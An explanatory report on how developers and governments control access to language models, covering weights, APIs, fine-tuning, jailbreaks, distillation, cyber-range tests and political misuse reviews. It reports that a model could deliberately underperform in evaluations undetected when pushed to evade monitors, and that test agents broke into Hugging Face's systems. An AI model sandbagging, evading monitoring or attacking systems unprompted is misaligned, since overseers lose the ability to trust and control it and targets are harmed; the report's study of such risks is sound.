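# Controlling Who May Use, Deploy or Modify a Language Model

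## What access to a language model means

A language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write, translate, answer questions and produce computer code. The companies that develop these models decide who may use them, build them into products or alter them, and governments increasingly take part in those decisions. Companies and governments limit access because it is hard to confine a model's abilities to good purposes. A model that helps an engineer find and repair flaws in a hospital's network can also help an intruder find them, and one that drafts leaflets for a candidate can also draft them for a foreign influence campaign. The limits include filters inside the product, identity checks on customers, contract terms and licences that a government requires. In 2026 the makers of several leading models restricted access to them, and the US government then added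 its own restrictions.

"Access" to a language model can mean different things. A nurse who types a question into a chatbot has access to a model, and so does a laboratory that keeps the complete model on its own disks. The company behind the model can cut off the nurse within seconds, but it can't cut off the laboratory.

### The parts of a deployed model

The core of a language model is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the program gives useful answers. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model and alter it. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on new data to make it better at some task or to change how it behaves.

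People rarely use a language model on its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, distinguishes the model from the system around it, which may include content filters and a chat window. The system also holds the company's customer accounts and usage records. Both the model and the system contain safeguards, which are measures meant to prevent harmful use. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and the weights store the results of that training. Filters and monitoring run separately on the company's servers. A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to give help that its safeguards are meant to prevent. Someone who has only the weights does not have the filters, and can remove the trained refusals by fine-tuning the model.

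Because so much of the control lies outside the weights, a company can sell one model as two products. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did this in June 2026. It opened Claude Fable 5 to the public behind classifiers, separate AI systems that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and route them to a weaker model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with the cyber safeguards lifted, to a small group of network defenders and infrastructure companies. The classifiers were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most Fable customers were in effect using Mythos. Anthropic later suspended and then restored access to both products, which was possible only because customers did not hold the weights.

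### Provider, modifier, deployer, end user

Suppose a company trains a model and runs it on its own servers. A software vendor fine-tunes the model on discharge letters and sells the result as a chatbot. A hospital buys the chatbot for its wards, and a nurse asks it to shorten a patient's record. The company is the provider, the vendor is a modifier, the hospital is a deployer and the nurse is an end user. The vendor is also a deployer, because it built the model into its own product. If the hospital's staff fine-tuned the chatbot again, the hospital would become a modifier too. These terms describe roles, and one organisation can have several at once.

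No one in this chain sees all of it. The provider sees requests arrive under the vendor's account but may never learn which hospital they come from. The hospital knows its nurses but has to rely on the vendor to explain what the fine-tuning changed.

### Five ways of reaching a model

A chat product gives the narrowest access. The user types into the provider's website or application and reads the answers. The provider chooses the version of the model, its standing instructions and its filters, and can change any of them for everybody at once. It can also close a user's account, but it cannot take back an answer the user has already read.

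A programming interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the model. The customer can then give other people access through its own product, as the vendor does with the hospital. The provider can still refuse a request, cap the volume or cancel the customer's credentials. Cancelling credentials cuts off all of the customer's users, so if the provider cancels the vendor's because of one abusive client, the hospital's chatbot also stops working on every ward.

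With hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads examples and the provider trains the model further on its own servers. The customer gets its own version of the model but never receives the weights. The provider can inspect the examples, test the altered model before switching it on, and delete it afterwards. However, the new training may weaken the refusals the provider built into the model, whether or not the customer intended it to.

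Safety researchers and outside auditors often want to examine a model's internals. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access. With black-box access, the evaluator sends queries and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds such things as the probability that the model gave to each word and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data. White-box access gives access to the activations, which are the intermediate numbers that the model computes while it works on an input, and the gradients, which show how a change in each weight would change the result. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model for any of this and can work through an interface or at the developer's premises. But researchers have worked out parts of a model's design from word probabilities alone, and Charnock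 and colleagues warn that white-box access might let an evaluator recover some of the weights. The evaluator keeps whatever it has worked out even after the provider ends the session.

Anyone who has a model's weights needs no one's permission to do any of these things. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the vendor could fine-tune on its own machines and the hospital could run the chatbot in its own building, which is attractive because patient records would never leave. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, a 2026 study, assigns responsibility for the safeguards in the model itself to the provider when customers use an API and to the deployer when they use open weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that hosting sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but nobody can recall the copies already made or force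 their holders to install a corrected version. Someone who has the weights may still lack the means to run the model, and *Beyond Release* (2025) points out that the cost may be a greater burden for researchers than for companies that deploy it.

The table compares what a provider can do while a model stays on its servers with what the provider can do once others have downloaded the weights.

| Act | What it involves | Model on the provider's servers | Weights in other hands |
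|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Sending requests and reading answers | Provider can filter requests, limit their number and close the account | Provider has no technical means to stop it; a licence may forbid some uses |
| Deployment | Building the model into a product or a workplace | Provider can refuse approval or cancel credentials, which stops the product for all its users | Provider can invoke the licence but cannot switch the product off |
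| Fine-tuning | Training the model further on new data | Provider can screen the data, test the result and delete the altered version | Holder can train away refusals without the provider's knowledge |
| Copying | Taking the weights, or training another model on the answers | Provider can guard the weights and watch for suspicious traffic; it cannot recall a copy or an imitation | Holder can pass on any number of copies |

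The five forms of access can be ranked only roughly from most closed to most open. For example, a customer with hosted fine-tuning may be able to remove a refusal that an auditor with a much better view of the model's internals cannot. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels from fully closed to fully open, and the International AI Safety Report uses seven, with hosted fine-tuning as a separate level.

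### From staged release to a programming interface

The practice of rationing access goes back to GPT-2, a text generator that is weak by today's standards. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) announced the model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (essentially, weights), in February and explained why the company would not publish it. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce misleading news, impersonation and spam, so it released a much smaller version. In May it adopted what it called staged release, publishing successively larger versions with time to study the effects of each. It released a version with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. During this period, four partner research institutions studied the unreleased version.

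At the end of GPT-2's staged release, OpenAI reported no strong evidence of misuse. One of its partners, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, had shown that fine-tuned versions of the model could write propaganda for four extremist positions. In a survey by another partner, Cornell University, people gave text from the full model a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI took the small difference as a reason to release the full model. It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay prevented anything. By August, OpenAI had already spoken with more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. A developer can halt a staged release but can't reverse it, because the weights published at each stage can't be recalled.

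In June 2020, OpenAI released GPT-3 only through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons, two of which had little to do with safety: the company needed revenue, and most people could not run models that large. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas with an open-source model "access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications". Customers had to apply for access, and OpenAI reviewed each application built on GPT-3 before it could go live. It asked, among other things, how open-ended the application was and who its end users were. OpenAI also promised to cut off access for uses such as harassment, spam and covert political campaigning.

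### Structured access and the only copy

Shevlane (2022) argued for this practice in *Structured Access*. A model is information, which people can inspect and copy, but it is also a tool they can use. Most earlier debate about publication treated models as information and focused on how much to reveal. Shevlane objects that no amount is right, because users who know too little cannot run the model at all, and those who know enough can run it for any purpose. The chapter's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its developers worried about its offensive remarks, so they published it without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not get any text from it or found substitute code online and had a fully working model. Recipients can also pass the information on, and the developer cannot take it back.

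Shevlane proposes letting people use a model without giving them the information behind it, an approach called structured access. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who may use the model and for what. They can be built into the software or take the form of procedures, such as vetting customers and turning away anyone who wants a medical diagnosis. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to escape the use controls. GPT-2 does not qualify as structured access because OpenAI did nothing to prevent modification, so Shevlane classes it as selective disclosure. Software on a user's own machine could in principle carry both sets of controls, for example through encrypted weights that work only with a key, but Shevlane considers this difficult and prefers the cloud. *Sharing Powerful AI Models*, Shevlane's short summary of the chapter,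 adds that the harm a technology does often becomes clear only when it is too late to reverse, and that a provider that has kept the weights can still restrict or withdraw access.

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the only copy of the model, or at least that every copy stays with organisations that apply the same rules. That was in doubt almost from the start, because OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products three months after the API opened (OpenAI, 2020). Theft would make the assumption false, although the International AI Safety Report identified no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025.

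Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another to copy its abilities, has done more damage and requires no access to the weights. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies. Shevlane foresaw this kind of copying and suggested a quota on each user's queries. But Anthropic's figures average roughly 670 exchanges per account, and many honest customers would exceed that. The copies are imperfect but can still matter, and Anthropic expects them to lack the original's safeguards.

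A rival can also build an equally capable model and publish its weights. The International AI Safety Report estimated that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If that is right, keeping a model on one's own servers mostly delays the public release of similar capabilities. Whether the delay justifies the burden on legitimate users depends on what defenders do in that time.

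*Toward Open Weight Models Without Risks* (2026) proposes publishing weights that anyone can run as an ordinary model, with restricted abilities available only to people who have a key that rearranges the weights. If this lock could withstand determined attackers, a provider could publish the weights and still control who can use the restricted abilities.

Shevlane concedes that structured access could give a few companies a great deal of power, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the rules. Shevlane also doubts that open release spreads power as its supporters hope, because it lets each user do as they like with the model but gives none of them a say in what others do. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) objects that both Solaiman and Shevlane describe decisions a developer makes about its own interface, and proposes that regulators run the tiers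 instead. This criticism is a little unfair to Shevlane, though it describes the practice of 2020 accurately enough.

### What an access rule has to settle

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) was one of two papers from late 2024 that treated access as a subject in its own right. It divides each access decision into which part of the model is offered, what the recipient may do with it, and which group receives it. The paper warns that loose access can let a dangerous model spread until it can't be recalled, and that tight access delays safety research and leaves decisions to a few people. It also acknowledges that hardly anyone had measured how much difference each form of access makes.

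In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) proposed that developers test what a model can do under each form of access, assess the groups that might receive access, and commit in advance to conditions for granting or revoking it. They noted that OpenAI referred in its safety framework to restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not specify who counted as trusted. Several companies now try to fill that gap with trusted-access programmes.

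Anyone who writes an access rule therefore has to settle what was reviewed, who is allowed access, and how the rule is enforced. In the hospital chatbot example, the provider may have tested its own model thoroughly, but the nurse uses the version that the vendor altered. The provider approved the vendor but has never checked the hospital staff who use the chatbot. It can enforce its rule only through the vendor's account, and it could not do even that if the vendor had started from downloaded weights.

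## How security risks are reviewed before access is granted

A provider needs to estimate what attackers would gain before it opens a model to the public or lets some customers do more with it. Companies and government testers follow roughly the same steps. They decide which attackers they are worried about and what those attackers would try to do, measure whether the model can help, and test whether the safeguards prevent this. They then estimate how much extra harm would follow, weigh it against what defenders would gain, and choose between general release, restricted release and no release. In practice, the leading companies mostly replace the estimate of harm with a capability threshold, which is simpler to apply but cruder.

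### Who might attack, and how

A threat model is a specific account of who would misuse the language model, against what target and by what route. An intelligence service already employs people who can write exploits (code that takes advantage of a software flaw), so a language model mainly saves it time, while a beginner may be unable to write an exploit without one. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules on catastrophic risk, also distinguishes between attackers by ability in its thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. One threshold covers people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, and another covers well-resourced teams, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs.

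OpenAI's review of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September 2026, began with two ways the model could cause harm. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), malicious users might get the model to attack well-defended systems, or the model might break into a system unprompted. OpenAI had reason to worry about unprompted break-ins because agents taking one of its cyber tests had recently compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although Astra was not involved. Checking customers' identities doesn't stop a model from breaking into systems by itself, so OpenAI had to isolate its training systems and monitor what the model did both inside and outside the company.

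### What the model can do

Evaluators often switch off the safeguards for this step because they want to know what the model could do for someone who got past them. OpenAI first ran Astra on ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model has to write exploits for known flaws. Astra scored 100%, but material about those flaws could have been in its training data, so OpenAI collected 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra exploited these far more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol did, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Human experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra built an attack that ran commands on the computer as soon as someone opened a web file. In the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's rights to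 full control.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the outside security evaluator Irregular, reports less one-sided results. Irregular asked the models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy challenges, against 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and on 39% of the hard ones, against 17%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top class, which Irregular calls Elite. The same model can get a perfect score on one test and zero on the top level of another, which is a good reason not to base an access decision on a single benchmark.

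Any strong general model may need a cyber review, even if its developer didn't train it to hack. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested GPT-5.5 in the spring of 2026 and concluded that models increasingly gain cyber skills as a by-product of getting better at programming and acting more autonomously, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*.

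### The AISI network tests

AISI also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small and weakly defended company network. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

AISI then spent five months building a much harder cyber range, called Zero Energy. Its purpose, according to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), is to test whether a model can find and exploit a way into a company network in which nobody has planted one. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the imaginary company does sensitive commercial research. Its network has three separately managed groups of Windows accounts and machines, one of them for research, and encrypts or signs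 its internal traffic. It also has a dedicated workstation for administrators, and software that watches each machine for attacks. AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design.

Each model started on a computer on the network, with no password for any of the company's accounts. AISI told it to obtain the stored, scrambled password of the chief administrator account in the research group, and gave it no further guidance.

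Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate of only about 78%, but the larger uncertainty is how the models would do on other networks, since every run attacked the same one.

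Several conditions favoured the models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) stresses that the cyber safeguards were off, so the results do not describe the product that the public uses. Zorz lists the others:

- No security staff, human or AI, watched the network or responded to alarms.
- AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including the one that guards stored credentials, because they did not work well in the simulation.
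- The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models disguise their traffic as coming from inside the network, so they could reach protected machines without first breaking into the outer ones.

The missing defenders seem the most important of these, because a 15-hour run gives a competent security team plenty of time to notice something. The router mistake is harder to judge. Real networks are full of such mistakes, but this one let the models skip a stage that AISI had meant them to complete. On the other hand, AISI pointed out that better supporting software, a larger budget or a human guide could each have improved the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most when deciding on access.

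### Whether the safeguards hold

If a model can help an attacker do serious damage with its safeguards off, reviewers next measure how often an attacker can get that help with the safeguards on. When OpenAI tested Astra's trained refusals with a set of jailbreak attempts, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The improvement is large, but an 8.5% failure rate still matters if an attacker can keep trying. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give the attacker about a 59% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, because some jailbreaks fail every time and others keep working once someone finds them. Besides relying on refusals, OpenAI runs classifiers over the conversations, looks for abuse afterwards, and makes the model more cautious for accounts it considers risky, so a persistent attacker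 risks losing the account before the tenth attempt. *Path to Astra* does not give a comparable failure rate for all these safeguards together, which would be more useful to a reviewer than the refusal rate.

### Marginal risk

A model can be capable of harm and still add little to what people could already do. Marginal risk is the harm that the model adds, and a reviewer can write it as a sum over types of attacker:

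marginal risk = Σ (number of attackers) × (rise in chance of success due to the model) × (harm per success)

In an invented example, 200 criminals try to extort money from hospitals, and a model raises each one's chance of success from 5% to 8%. Each success does $2 million of damage. The model adds 200 × 0.03 = 6 expected successes, so its marginal risk is $12 million. If the provider vets its customers and only a tenth of the criminals get access, the marginal risk falls to $1.2 million.

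To make a decision, the reviewer also needs to estimate the benefit of each type of release. Suppose general release would let hospitals and software companies prevent $10 million of damage, and restricted release, which leaves out many of the smaller organizations, would let them prevent $6 million. The table shows what happens when one assumption at a time is wrong. All the figures are invented.

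| Assumption | General release: added harm and net benefit | Restricted release: added harm and net benefit | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | $12m; −$2m | $1.2m; +$4.8m | Restricted |
| Success rises to 6%, not 8% | $4m; +$6m | $0.4m; +$5.6m | General |
| Each success does $20m of damage | $120m; −$110m | $12m; −$6m | None |
| The 20 criminals who get through vetting are skilled: their success rises from 5% to 15%, at $10m each | $30.8m; −$20.8m | $20m; −$14m | None |

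An error of two percentage points in the success rate of hospital extortion changes the answer, and nobody knows the rate that precisely. The last row shows that the formula has to separate types of attacker, because vetting that stops 90% of attackers stops less than 90% of the harm if the ones who get through are the most capable.

The result also depends on what attackers could use instead. If a free open-weight model already raised the criminals' chances to 7%, the new model would add one percentage point instead of three, and general release would be the better option. In cyber tests during 2026, AISI found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with the best closed models, which it had earlier put at 6 to 10 months. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* gives the newer figure as four months, though about seven on The Last Ones. AISI warned that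 this does not predict how soon open models will match the recent jumps, so a provider can't assume that a free equivalent of Astra will arrive by the spring.

This reasoning can mislead when several companies use it. Suppose two of them are about to release equally capable models. Each can treat the other's release as given and find that its own adds almost no harm, although together they cause the full $12 million of harm. Anthropic's policy has moved some way towards this view of risk. The company used to promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It now argues that if one developer paused, the only effect might be that less careful ones took the lead, and it separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The argument has some force, but any developer can use it, including a careless one.

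### A trial with novices in the laboratory

The rise in the chance of success is the hardest number to obtain, and a randomised trial is the most direct way to measure it. Hong and colleagues ran one between June and August 2025 (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to a group that could use language models or a group that had only the internet. The participants worked in a real laboratory on five tasks that together resemble the process of building a virus from genetic material.

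The main measure, which the researchers chose in advance, was how many people completed the core of the process. Four of 77 did so with language models (5.2%) and five of 76 without them (6.6%), a difference that chance could easily explain. The group with models did better on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

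The trial was too small to rule out that models help novices. Only nine people finished the whole process, so it could not have detected a moderate effect on completion. For single tasks, the interval runs from a slight hindrance to more than a doubling of success. Applied to a 5% chance of success, purely as arithmetic, that gives anything from 3.7% to 13.1%, and the table of invented figures shows how much a difference of that size matters. The trial does show that high scores on written biology tests are a poor guide to what a beginner can do in the lab with a model's help.

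The models in the trial are also more than a year old. A laboratory trial takes months to run and analyse, while a provider may replace its best model several times a year, so reviewers of a new model have to extrapolate from results with an older one. Anthropic's July 2026 policy, written after the results came out, still commits the company to its existing protections for models that could significantly help a novice obtain such weapons. That seems reasonable given the possible harm and the width of the interval.

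### Capability thresholds

Companies commit to taking certain measures once a model reaches a stated level of ability, but they rarely publish figures for the number of attackers or the harm per successful attack.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a model at the High level could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one at the Critical level could open up new ones. OpenAI will not deploy a High model until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, and at Critical it requires safeguards during development too, whether or not it plans a release. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when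 given only a general goal. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a replacement was on the way, but OpenAI still rated its autumn models on the old scale.

Anthropic's policy has four thresholds: two for biological and chemical weapons, one for AI systems that might sabotage the organisations relying on them, and one for AI that automates research. None is specifically about cyberattacks. In December, Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of the policy, which took effect in July, as current.

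The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses "critical capability levels". The cyber level comes closest to the marginal-risk formula because it depends on whether the model's help with high-impact attacks would add to expected harm on a severe scale. Google DeepMind also runs early-warning tests designed to raise an alert before a model reaches the level.

| Company | Threshold | Effect on access |
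|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | No deployment until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk |
| OpenAI | Critical | The same, with safeguards during development as well |
| Anthropic | Helps people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | Classifiers screen general use; trusted users can get exemptions |
| Anthropic | Replaces scarce experts in making novel weapons | The same protections over a wider range of uses |
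| Anthropic | Possible sabotage by AI; automated research | Mainly risk reports, internal monitoring and security, not limits on customers |
| Google DeepMind | Critical capability level for misuse | General release only after an internal body accepts a written case that the risk is acceptable |

### What "Critical" did to Astra

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after confirming the model's "Critical" rating. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had paused some of its frontier training, including part of Astra's, for two weeks, and had held back certain larger training runs for longer. In August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, and it strengthened its safeguards without waiting for proof. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

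The rating delayed Astra's public release and restricted some of its functions. Ordinary customers got the model with refusals, classifiers and monitoring. For advanced security work, OpenAI first admitted a small group of testers and planned to extend access through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra received the same rating when OpenAI launched it in November. AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra and later said that its results supported the rating for both models, but it published the results only after both were on the market.

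Restricting a model's functions also hinders the people the review is supposed to protect. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits would block some legitimate work by businesses and agencies trying to repair their own systems (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026). Anthropic has imposed similar limits, although no cyber threshold prompted them. Its generally available models block most cyber work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Vetted defenders can apply for more access, and an earlier scheme, Project Glasswing, gave Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software.

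Decisions not to release a model have usually been temporary. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported in November that Anthropic was holding back a model to develop better protections against hacking. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company might wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. During such a delay, a company can give defenders restricted access to the model.

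### Hidden abilities, self-assessment and new tools

It is easier to show by testing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. The evaluator may have given the model too little time, poor instructions or the wrong software, and a more patient attacker may get better results. The model may also perform below its ability. OpenAI found that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately do badly in evaluations without being detected. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, or recognise tests more often, than the company believes.

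OpenAI replies that its findings come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra is otherwise less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security rules. This is reassuring about the model's usual behavior, but it doesn't restore confidence in a low score. OpenAI had a better answer in August, when it acted because it could not rule out the Critical level. Weak testing leads to more caution if a company has to show that a model falls below a threshold, but to release if it has to show that the model is above it.

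Providers also judge their own products. At OpenAI, an internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its severe-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). Companies also write the thresholds and can change them. Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons in May. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objected that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to a Critical model and had written almost nothing about the tests it would use. The wording of the thresholds also leaves room for judgement. The first condition for Critical refers to "many" systems, while OpenAI's published evidence for Astra's rating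 featured one browser and one operating system.

OpenAI's rating of Astra is well supported. The company gave the model the worst rating on its scale, at some commercial cost, and two outside evaluators also found a sharp rise in ability. But the dangerous mistake would be to understate a model's risk, and outsiders can catch that only if they can test the model. AISI needed a version without safeguards, which only OpenAI could supply, and AISI has not yet reported Zero Energy results for any other company's models. Anthropic now requires that at least one external reviewer evaluate each part of its unredacted risk reports, though different reviewers may read different parts. US agencies use their own classified benchmarks.

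Even an accurate review covers a model only with a particular set of tools. OpenAI's description of Astra's ability includes the words "with the right tools and access", and Astra's exploit scores come from the version for defenders, not the ordinary product. A customer who connects a model to a code-testing program, a library of known flaws or a team of other agents may get abilities that nobody measured. Providers can test the strongest set-up they can build and leave a margin below the threshold. They can also repeat the review when they add a major tool themselves, but if the vendor behind the hospital's chatbot connects it to the hospital's network, the provider will see at most a change in the traffic.

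## How political risks are reviewed

Almost everyone agrees that breaking into a hospital's network is harmful, so a security reviewer can focus on how likely it is. Political uses are harder to classify. Persuading voters is a normal part of campaigning, and a police force that lawfully searches its records with a language model could use the same model to look for critics of the government. A reviewer therefore has to decide which political uses count as harm before measuring anything, and governments and companies decide this differently.

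### Four kinds of political harm

A covert influence campaign is an attempt to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it or what they want, roughly as OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) defines it. The harm comes from deceiving people about the source, so even accurate posts can be part of such a campaign. Large-scale persuasion of voters can be entirely open, but the worry is that one party or company could hold millions of tailored conversations at almost no cost.

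A state can also use a model for surveillance or repression, for example to read intercepted messages or compile files on dissidents. Finally, a provider or someone who modifies the model can tune it to favour one party or government. This affects people who never asked for political advice, such as a student who wants a neutral summary of a bill.

| Risk | What a reviewer can measure | What the measurement misses |
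|---|---|---|
| Covert influence campaign | Whether the model writes posts for invented people; how many real people an exposed campaign reached | Campaigns that nobody has exposed |
| Persuasion of voters | Change in opinion after a conversation, compared with a control group | Whether voters would hold such a conversation outside a study |
| Surveillance or repression by a state | Whether the model agrees to profile critics; what data the agency holds; what the contract permits | What the agency does on a closed network |
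| Model tuned to favour one side | Differences between answers to matched requests from opposite sides | Slant on topics that nobody thought to test |

### What influence campaigns have achieved

Most of the evidence on covert campaigns comes from providers, who can read the requests sent from accounts they ban. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes four covert influence operations, including one that the company calls China's "Cyber Special Operations". The operators typically combined AI with websites and social media accounts, and rarely used only one platform.

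One user connected to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. OpenAI concluded from the requests that Chinese law enforcement was running a large and sustained effort to suppress dissent. A model can recognise a hostile purpose more easily when a request states it than when the request is to edit a status report, which looks like office work.

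The same difficulty appears in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). As part of an effort to influence American debates about AI, some accounts invented Americans and Chinese immigrants who would encourage an influencer to criticise the United States. They also asked for code to automate logins, and had ChatGPT extract usernames and format data for spreadsheets. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) traces two clusters of accounts to a likely origin in China. A test that asks a model to write propaganda would miss much of the help these accounts received. OpenAI's investigators therefore look for patterns in an account's behaviour rather than judging requests one at a time, as its October 2025 report explains.

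Reviewers can use the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published through the Brookings Institution in 2020, before joining OpenAI, to estimate what an influence campaign achieved. In the lowest of its six categories, a campaign stays within one community on one platform. Higher categories require it to spread across platforms, reach the mainstream press or win over celebrities, and the highest covers campaigns that provoke a policy response or call for violence. When OpenAI published its first full report on influence operations in May 2024, it placed all five campaigns in the second category or lower.

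Later reports show more varied uses of AI but little sign of larger audiences. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), published that June, covered ten cases, including comment spam apparently from the Philippines and influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. Nimmo told NPR at the time that AI had not generally brought the operations more engagement. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that ran more than 100 false accounts for several clients. The service used Claude to write for the accounts and to decide when each should comment, share or like a post. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but none of the content went viral. Anthropic thought the operator wanted a lasting presence more than sudden success.

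These results suggest that the campaigns were limited by the size of their audience rather than by how much text they could produce. If so, the models' marginal risk was small. However, a provider is more likely to catch careless operators, chooses which cases to publish, and cannot see the requests of operators who run open-weight models themselves. Audience size is also the wrong measure for some campaigns, such as one meant to frighten a single exile into silence, because only that person needs to read the messages.

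### How far a conversation can move voters

In December 2025, *Science* and *Nature* published large experiments on political persuasion by chatbots. For the *Science* study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 adults in the UK and tested 19 language models on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, talked with a model instructed to change their minds, and rated the statement again. The researchers compared participants' opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation.

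The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. They moved opinion by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, and by 15.2 points among people who had disagreed at the start. Conversations with two OpenAI models moved opinion 41% and 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

In the *Nature* study, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the two leading candidates in the American, Canadian or Polish elections of 2024 and 2025. A fourth experiment concerned a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs. More than 2,000 people took part in the American election experiment. Bailey and Torres (2025) report in *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* that after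 about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris, likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point preference scale. This does not mean that 3.9% of them changed their vote. Lin and colleagues found effects well above those usually reported for political advertising, and about a third of the effect lasted more than a month.

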